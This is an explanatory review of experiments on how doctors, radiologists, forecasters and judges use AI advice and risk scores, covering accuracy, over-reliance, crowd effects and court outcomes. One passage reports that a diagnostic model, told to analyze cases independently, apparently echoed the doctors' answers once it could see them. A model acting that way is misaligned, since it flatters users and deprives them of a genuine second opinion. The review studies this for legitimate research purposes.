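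Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 85% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, scores on the altered cases fell by about 28 points. A tool that made such errors in one case in twenty would then lower scores by about 1.4 points on average, and its correct advice might easily raise them by more. The trial can't show whether it would, because every physician had access to AI advice. Every physician had also been trained, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

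### Language models as diagnostic advisers

In these studies the researchers controlled the errors, but other trials have given doctors an unmodified language model and measured the net effect. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

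The doctors' median score was barely higher with GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had carefully developed. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because clinicians had already collected and summarized the relevant facts for each case. On a ward, doctors have to work out what to ask and which test results matter.

The same group found a benefit in a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). It tested decisions about care, which may have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a large nodule in a patient's lung might order an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to return, or repeated scans if his life expectancy is short. The 92 physicians received the facts of each case in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43%, compared with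 36% for those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 44%, so this time the doctors who had it did about as well as the model.

Poor prompting, a common explanation for the first result, doesn't easily explain why the second was better, because both trials used GPT-4 at about the same time, with doctors who had little or no training in it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the tasks, the available information, the scoring or how doctors used the model could explain the difference.

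Scoring probably explains some of the difference between the trials. The second trial gave points for good ideas without deducting any for bad ones, which favors long and thorough answers. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the benefit fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. Graders judged that about 8% of the answers in each group could lead to severe harm, despite the difference in scores. The two trials may also disagree less than they seem to, because the first was small and its results are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.

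Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the cases from the first trial but gave the doctors a fixed procedure, in which they pasted the whole case into a customized version of GPT-4 that produced its own analysis. One group saw this analysis before answering, while the other answered first. For the second group, the model then compared their answers with its own, pointed out disagreements and commented on both. Of the 70 doctors, those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the model and 82% afterwards.

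Pasting in the case solved the problem of missing details, and the comparison made disagreements hard to overlook. Some of the improvement in the second group may have come from looking at the case again. The order of the two opinions made no clear difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who gave their own answer first.

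A possible reason appears in the transcripts. The researchers had told the model to analyze each case before considering the doctor's answers, but when it could see those answers, its analysis seemed to follow them, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

### Advice during a consultation

In a consultation, a doctor has to draw out of the patient the facts that a written case lays out neatly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses and further questions while the doctor and patient talk. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly assigned the assistant to about half of the consultations.

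Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% of those without it. Their first choice was correct 57% of the time with the assistant and 48% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. The comparison favors the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up, which they could do in an ordinary clinic. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

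To measure over-reliance, the study also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, where doctors could not see it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 57% of the 51 assisted consultations and 40% of the unassisted ones. Doctors and the AI tend to make the same mistakes when they hear the same symptoms, so automation bias does not explain all of the 57%. The difference that might be due to the assistant was about 17 percentage points after adjustment, but the study was too small to show that it was above zero.

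Because doctors would have made many of the AI's mistakes on their own, other studies that count how often doctors agree with wrong advice may overstate how often the advice misled them. This overlap also limits how well doctors can catch the AI's mistakes.

The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest ones, where it fell by 8. It also seemed to help the weakest doctors most. These differences are probably exaggerated. Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how often unassisted doctors had solved them, so some cases counted as hard only because a few doctors happened to get them wrong. Accuracy on those cases would tend to be higher in the assisted group even if the assistant had no effect.

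### Explanations

Doctors might be better at spotting an AI's mistakes if they could see how it reached its diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases, each with a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

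| Form of advice | AI's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list of alternatives led to the most errors, even though doctors normally think about a difficult case this way. Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning gave radiologists something to check, whereas the list made them feel that every possibility was covered.

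The evidence that the reasoning itself helped is weaker than the table suggests. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so those radiologists received better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant, though this excluded the cases where the advice could have made the most difference. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation, but the AI's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four of the 20 cases. The experiment supports avoiding the list more strongly than it supports expecting the reasoning to expose errors.

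### How neglect and over-reliance can both occur

In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn that doctors may rely too much on AI and may also reject good advice from it. Both warnings can be true because the same amount of reliance on AI can be too much in one setting and too little in another.

Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. She can't tell which, so she follows the AI in half of the cases, at random. If the AI is right in 70, she accepts 35 of its correct suggestions and rejects the other 35. She also accepts 15 of its 30 wrong ones. She ends up right in 50 cases, when always following the AI would have made her right in 70, so on average she relies on it too little. But a researcher who looked only at the 30 wrong suggestions would find that she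 followed half of them, and would report automation bias. If the AI were right in only 30 of the 100 cases, the same habit would again make her right in 50, but always ignoring the AI would have made her right in 70.

The experiments differ in how reliable the AI's advice was. The AI in Agarwal's experiment was better than most of the radiologists, so they could lose a lot of accuracy by underweighting it. Dratsch made 30% of the suggestions wrong and Qazi altered half of the recommendations, so following the AI was much riskier in those experiments.

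The form of the advice also affects how doctors use it. Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities and moved part of the way toward them, but a doctor who sees a named diagnosis or a rating has to adopt or reject it. A doctor who would give an AI's probability only a quarter of its proper weight may still adopt its diagnosis when she has no firm view of her own.

Less experienced doctors tend to have more to gain from AI and are easier to mislead. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 Chinese physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made the less experienced physicians more accurate but gave specialists no significant benefit. When the correct disease was missing from the model's list, the physicians often failed to improve and sometimes did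 worse.

But in Agarwal and colleagues' data, neither a radiologist's experience nor her unassisted accuracy predicted whether the AI would help her. A later analysis they cite found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well. This makes sense, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can better tell when to rely on the AI.

### Separating the roles of doctors and AI

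If doctors can't combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital could have either the AI or a doctor read each X-ray alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the results of using the AI's prediction to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and better still if they did not see its prediction. The best policy therefore assigned most cases to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

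The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing an illness. If that cost is below $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient. If it is very high, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would send far more cases to a radiologist with the AI. The argument for keeping the two separate therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence, which better training or design might reduce.

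Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed separate roles for AI and radiologists in a 2025 editorial. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes three versions. The AI can prepare the clinical background before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can interpret the scan first and leave the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. Or the hospital can divide the cases, for example by letting the AI clear normal scans and send the rest to a radiologist.

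Only the third version follows directly from Agarwal's results. The first two divide the work on each case between the radiologist and the AI, so she no longer has to weigh its diagnosis against her own. But she still depends on the AI's work, since a background summary that omits the patient's cough could mislead her as much as a wrong diagnosis.

Dividing the cases also changes the base rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the AI clears 700 patients, of whom 5 are ill. The radiologist then reads the other 300 scans, and 95 of those patients are ill, so her base rate has risen from 10% to about 32%. If she keeps reading as if it were 10%, she will miss cases she should catch. If she knows why the AI passed these scans on, she has learned something about its predictions without seeing them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might behave differently under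 such a system, but their calculation does not allow for this.

Trials with real patients give some support for handing part of the work to AI. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening supported by AI. According to Sánchez, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the lighter workload did not seem to lead to more missed tumors. In another trial of 900 diabetic patients, an AI that screened for eye disease without a specialist found 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

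These are narrow tasks with many similar cases, so a hospital can measure the AI's error rate before relying on it. This is harder to do for an unusual patient with several illnesses. The MASAI trial did not test whether the radiologists would have done better without seeing the AI's opinion, so it is stronger evidence for giving AI a larger share of the work than for keeping the two opinions separate.

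## Experiments that gave forecasters AI help

The radiology experiments had to judge accuracy against the opinion of an expert panel. Forecasting experiments can use a better standard, the actual outcome. For example, researchers can check a July forecast of whether a central bank will cut interest rates in September once September has passed. Forecasting also suits the outside view because people can often look up how similar events turned out.

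Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose three of ten bridges open on time. A forecaster who trusts the builders' plans and gives every bridge an 80% chance of opening on time scores (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.46. One who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who uses the base rate of 30% scores 0.21. To do better than 0.21, a forecaster needs some idea of which bridges will be late. Giving 60% to the three bridges that open on time and 20% to the others would score 0.076.

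### Before language models

Two earlier projects gave forecasters statistical help. One was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In that competition, a system called SAGE combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models that extrapolate a series from its own past. According to *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), SAGE outperformed a baseline that used only people. That result measures the whole system, so the gain could come from pooling human and machine forecasts even if no forecaster's own judgment improved.

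The other project, Human Forest, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, is closer to Kahneman and Tversky's procedure. Forecasters define their own reference class and look up its base rate in a historical database before they answer. Someone predicting whether a cancer drug will pass its next trial might choose past trials of cancer drugs at the same stage. These forecasters outperformed a statistical model, but measuring how much the base rates helped them would require a comparison with forecasters who had none.

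### An assistant told to ignore base rates

Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. In November 2023 they asked 991 members of an online panel to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including a US stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, the ruble's exchange rate and the bitcoin network's computing power. Every participant had a chatbot and had to send it at least one message.

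One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to act as a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It was instructed to find a reference class, start from the base rate and then adjust for the details of the case. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, much weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

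The table shows how far off people's forecasts were on average. To make errors comparable across questions, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question.

| Chatbot | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Told to neglect base rates | 0.64 | 0.47 |
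| Told to start from base rates | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced errors by 24% to 28%, with no significant difference between them. If an assistant that neglects base rates helps people as much as one that starts from them, something other than the outside view must explain most of the gain. Perhaps any discussion of specific numbers helps people who have never thought about the question, such as how many migrants cross the Mediterranean in December.

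When the researchers asked each assistant directly for a forecast, the superforecasting version was closer to the truth on all six questions. On migrant arrivals, its forecast was 20% too high, while the other version's was 471% too high.

The bitcoin question largely explains why this advantage disappeared. Its answer was a very large number in an obscure unit, and many people with the superforecasting assistant or the weaker model gave answers that were far too low. Some may have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer in the group with the biased assistant was about 100,000 times as high and happened to be much closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. But the researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so this ranking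 needs to be replicated.

Even without the bitcoin question, the biased assistant produced about 70% of the superforecasting assistant's gain. The remaining 30% probably overstates what the outside view contributed, because the two sets of instructions also differed on overconfidence and on how to break a problem into parts, and the biased assistant was meant to be worse than an ordinary chatbot. But a model told to neglect base rates can still indicate roughly where a stock index usually stands, so some outside-view information may have reached both groups.

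Every group had a chatbot. The weaker model might have distracted people and made them less accurate than they would have been alone, which would exaggerate the benefit of the other two assistants. Schoenegger and colleagues think this is unlikely. They found no sign that the assistants helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones, although they judged skill from only a few short questions.

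In a tournament before this experiment, GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly more accurate than guesses made without any information. People in the experiment improved with help from a model that was probably a mediocre forecaster by itself, and people today use much better models.

### How people used the model

A better model doesn't guarantee better forecasts from its users. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot with 26 three-person teams in Berkeley. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen each used one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Each member then made a separate forecast.

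Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little thought of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, asking what could make the forecast wrong or what the market might have missed, and used it as a source of data.

| Forecasts | People | Brier score |
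|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 0.035 |

As a group, the people with AI scored about 0.135, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. This matches the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. The validators, who formed a view and then checked it with AI, did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Many organizations recommend this way of working, but Ming thinks the validators used the model to support their guesses instead of challenging them.

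These differences may not hold up, because the two most striking results come from nine people each. Ming also identified the styles afterwards, so the cyborgs may just have been better forecasters. The cyborgs differed from the other AI users in curiosity and intellectual humility by about four standard deviations, which means the two groups would hardly overlap. Psychologists rarely see gaps that large, which is a reason to distrust the categories. Ming writes that the cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, but their average score was slightly worse than the market's.

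The title's claim about model benchmarks has little support either. Ming treats intelligence as the human counterpart of a benchmark score and shows that, among people using AI, intelligence did not predict accuracy, while the ability to take other people's perspectives modestly did. This result compares people rather than models. The pilot divided only fourteen teams among four models, so it had little chance of detecting whether better models led to better forecasts.

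In a side experiment, 30 other people used a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. A slightly larger share of them worked like cyborgs (30%, compared with 21%). Those who would have copied an answer couldn't, and they scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Users rated the model 1 or 2 out of 10. Buçinca's participants similarly disliked the most effective forms of cognitive forcing.

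### AI forecasters against expert humans

AI forecasting has improved quickly. The main comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that draws its questions from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model, which had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters were still ahead in April 2026. The ForecastBench leaderboard reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gave their median forecast 70.9 and the best AI system 67.9, on an index where higher is better.

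By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgment about unusual events. The institute notes that questions from data series favor AI, because looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates helps in answering them.

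Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute has to extrapolate statistically from forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

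Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

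The best AI forecasters are therefore about as accurate as the best humans on questions of this kind, and far more accurate than most people who would consult them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) attributes much of this accuracy to speed. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit historical base rates where a person would rely on judgment. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best humans.

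Copying a good market is a sensible way for an AI to be accurate, but the resulting forecast doesn't give an independent opinion to a user who has already looked at the market. Good Judgment points out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and named market-based trackers as its "outside view".

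### What a less accurate person can add

Combining an AI's forecast with a less accurate person's can still improve on the AI's alone, as long as their errors differ and the person's forecast doesn't get too much weight. Suppose an AI's inflation forecasts typically miss by 1 percentage point and a person's miss by 2. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average misses by √(1² + 2²) / 2, or about 1.12 points, which is worse than the AI alone. With 80% of the weight on the AI and 20% on the person, the typical miss falls to about 0.89 points.

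People rarely give their own forecasts so little weight. In the judge-advisor experiments, they moved 39% of the way toward the advice on average. A person who did that here would miss by about 1.28 points, compared with 2 for her own forecast and 1 for the AI's. If the correlation between the two sets of errors reaches 0.5, giving the person's forecast any weight no longer improves on the AI's forecast alone.

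The same limits apply to yes-or-no forecasts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple rule that doesn't require anyone to weigh probabilities. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

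pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, the rule is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time. When people are right 70% of the time, involving them reduces accuracy once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time.

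Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine judgments, including 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. In all six, it was more accurate than the majority vote, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The machine alone was more accurate than the rule in all six, even where it was only slightly better than the people. The rule is useful to an organization that insists on human approval, but requiring that approval loses some accuracy. The rule also doesn't change anyone's own judgment, because nobody sees the AI's answer.

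People can contribute more when they have information the AI lacks. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested this in prediction markets on whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Their trading programs had been trained on 402 earlier replications and predate the use of language models for this purpose. In the hybrid markets, researchers who had received the papers in advance traded alongside the programs.

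The hybrid markets were more accurate than the programs alone in four of six fields. Three of the fields also had markets with only people, which did best in psychology, worst in sociology and about as well as the hybrid markets in economics. With five findings per field, chance could easily explain any of these differences.

In markets with only programs, the final prices gave all 30 findings between a 61% and a 76% chance of replicating. This was little more than a base rate, and a somewhat optimistic one, since 17 of the 30 replicated. In the hybrid markets, where researchers traded alongside the programs, prices varied much more between findings, but the researchers often moved them in the wrong direction. Converting the prices to Brier scores gives 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the hybrid markets, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Adding expert knowledge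 of each case to an outside view helped little here, because the experts could not tell well enough which findings were exceptions.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that a forecaster who doesn't know how good an AI is can still safely give its forecast some weight if it is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. She uses her own forecast to estimate what the AI will probably say, then moves her forecast slightly in the direction in which the AI's actual forecast differs from that estimate. If their errors do tend to go in the same direction, using the AI is safe only when her forecasts are poor enough, or the AI's are good enough, to outweigh the overlap.

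Human errors overlapped with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it in both data sets. On predictions of results from 43 survey experiments, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22. On ForecastBench it was 0.96, but that number is doubtful because the human forecasts in the data had an average squared error of 0.51, about twice the error of always answering 50%.

Byun and Wilder then tried to make the AI's errors less like human errors, for example by asking it to correct likely human mistakes or to argue against the obvious view. The contrarian instruction lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the survey experiments, the only negative correlation that any of the attempts produced. On the survey experiments, combining human predictions with the contrarian AI's reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human predictions alone,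 even though the contrarian AI was less accurate than the ordinary one. An AI meant to advise people may therefore need different training from one meant to forecast alone.

People may still forecast better than AI on some questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions but is unsure how well it handles conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, since they want to know what will happen if they act. De Neufville adds that they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it.

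A person may also be needed to decide what a forecast is for. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a bakery study in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but sales fell. If a lost customer costs more than an unsold loaf, the bakery should bake more than the amount in the most accurate demand forecast.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Averaging many people's forecasts cancels some of their errors, but shared advice can weaken this effect. If a hundred people each typically miss by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, their average typically misses by only 1. If they all consult the same AI, and it halves each person's typical miss to 5 points but gives everyone the same error, their average typically misses by 5 points instead of 1, even though each forecaster has improved.

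Something like this may have happened in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, who also compared the groups' median forecasts. Without the bitcoin question, the median forecast's error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 for the group with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 for the group with the biased one. Individuals with the biased assistant were more accurate than those in the control group, but their median forecast was much less accurate. A likely reason is that the biased assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, so its users' errors no longer canceled out.

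With the bitcoin question included, the biased assistant's group had the best median of the three, because overestimating happened to help on that question. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about crowds. Their results do suggest that the danger to crowds depends on the assistant, because the superforecasting version did not make its group's median worse with or without that question. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice likewise made individuals more accurate but harmed the crowd's judgment.

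Using many AI systems does not automatically restore the variety. On Metaculus, the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. The additional bots may have been less accurate, or may have shared errors because they relied on the same few underlying models.

An organization that relies on a single analyst can ignore this problem and give her the best AI available. The problem matters more to an organization that averages the forecasts of fifty analysts. It could ask them to record their forecasts before they consult the AI, which would preserve the variety among them. It could then add the AI's forecast to the average once, weighted by the AI's past accuracy.

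## Field studies of risk scores in courts, child welfare and hiring

A forecaster eventually learns whether the central bank cut interest rates, whatever she predicted, but a judge may never learn whether her prediction was right, because her decision can prevent the outcome. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until his trial or must pay bail first. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates the chance that he will miss a court date or commit a new crime. If he stays in jail he can do neither, so nobody learns what he would have done if released.

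Researchers call it the selective labels problem when the decisions being studied determine whose outcomes are recorded. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and the police rearrest 14 of them. Those 14 mistakes are on record, but the records don't show which of the 30 defendants she jailed were harmless.

The 30 might have behaved worse than released defendants with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons that the score leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. A better method than assuming that the two groups are alike is to compare judges, since many courts assign cases to them more or less at random. The judges' defendants are then alike on average, so if one judge releases 70% and another releases 90%, researchers can use the lenient judge's record to estimate how the additional 20% behave. They still need assumptions about the people whom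 even the most lenient judge keeps in jail.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in 2018 to compare judges with a machine learning algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that the simulated algorithm could reduce crime, mainly measured as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones.

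These estimates describe what would happen if an algorithm made the decisions. In nearly all courts the judge decides, and she may have goals other than preventing crime, such as giving the punishment an offense deserves. A lenient sentence for a high-risk defendant therefore does not prove that she misjudged the risk. Bail decisions are easier to interpret, because the law required the judges in Kleinberg's data to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

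### How accurate the scores are

Most of the scores in use are simple checklists that add up points for age, earlier convictions and similar facts. When one defendant later missed court or reoffended and another did not, the six pretrial tools in one review gave the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time. The figure was 57% to 75% for nine tools used in sentencing, counting only studies with more than 500 people. Random guessing would give 50%, and the survival formula in SUPPORT scored about 78%.

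More data and better algorithms may not help much. In one comparison, a rule that used only a defendant's age and earlier missed court dates did nearly as well as machine learning models with 64 features. Future crime is hard to predict from the facts courts record.

Outcomes are also hard to measure accurately. Researchers usually count rearrests or new convictions, but many crimes go unreported, and arrests depend partly on how heavily the police patrol an area. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that very few studies check calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match actual rates.

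Many tools give the judge a label such as "moderate risk" instead of a probability. The label ranks the defendant against others but doesn't show how often people like him reoffend. The judge therefore gets only part of an outside view, and she has to guess the base rate to combine it with her own evidence by Bayes' rule.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) take Kentucky and Virginia as case studies and argue that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them. Both states gave judges the scores in the hope of jailing fewer people.

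In 2011 a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. One likely reason is that many defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Most of the change then disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

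Kentucky also had a program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025) estimates that it cut the hours arrested people spent in jail by 43%. The share who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant rise in rearrests. The program had a much larger effect on detention than the advice to judges did, although it covered only minor cases, where release is easiest to accept.

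Virginia used its score in sentencing. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, courts statewide scored eligible people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses. If the score was below a cut-off, a checked box on the front of the sentencing worksheets recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

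Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off, who were recommended for an alternative to incarceration, with people just above it, who had almost the same score but no recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison and had sentences about 23% shorter. So judges responded to the advice, though they followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases.

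Overall, judges sent as many nonviolent offenders to jail and prison as before. They apparently treated an empty box as advice too, and became harsher toward people who did not get the recommendation. Locking up higher-risk people instead of lower-risk ones should still have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point in their main analysis, while some other measures suggested a slight fall. In the later published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

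Age is a large part of the explanation. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult added 9. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed the tool completely.

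Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether judges departed from the tool because they had information about a defendant's risk that the tool lacked. They built a second risk prediction from court records and found it unrelated to the departures. This is only weak evidence that judges had no such information, since the second prediction would also leave out anything a judge learned in the courtroom.

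Judges also used the scores less over time. In a survey, about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% said they relied mainly on experience. One judge commented, "I also don't go to psychics." Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this decline as evidence against the fear that judges would come to follow such tools blindly.

A meta-analysis of 22 studies of risk tools found more favorable results. With the tools, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, a court that adopted a score as part of a wider reform might have jailed fewer people even without the score.

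### Recommendations and blame

Virginia's second tool, for sex offenders, could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, and only for people with high scores. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

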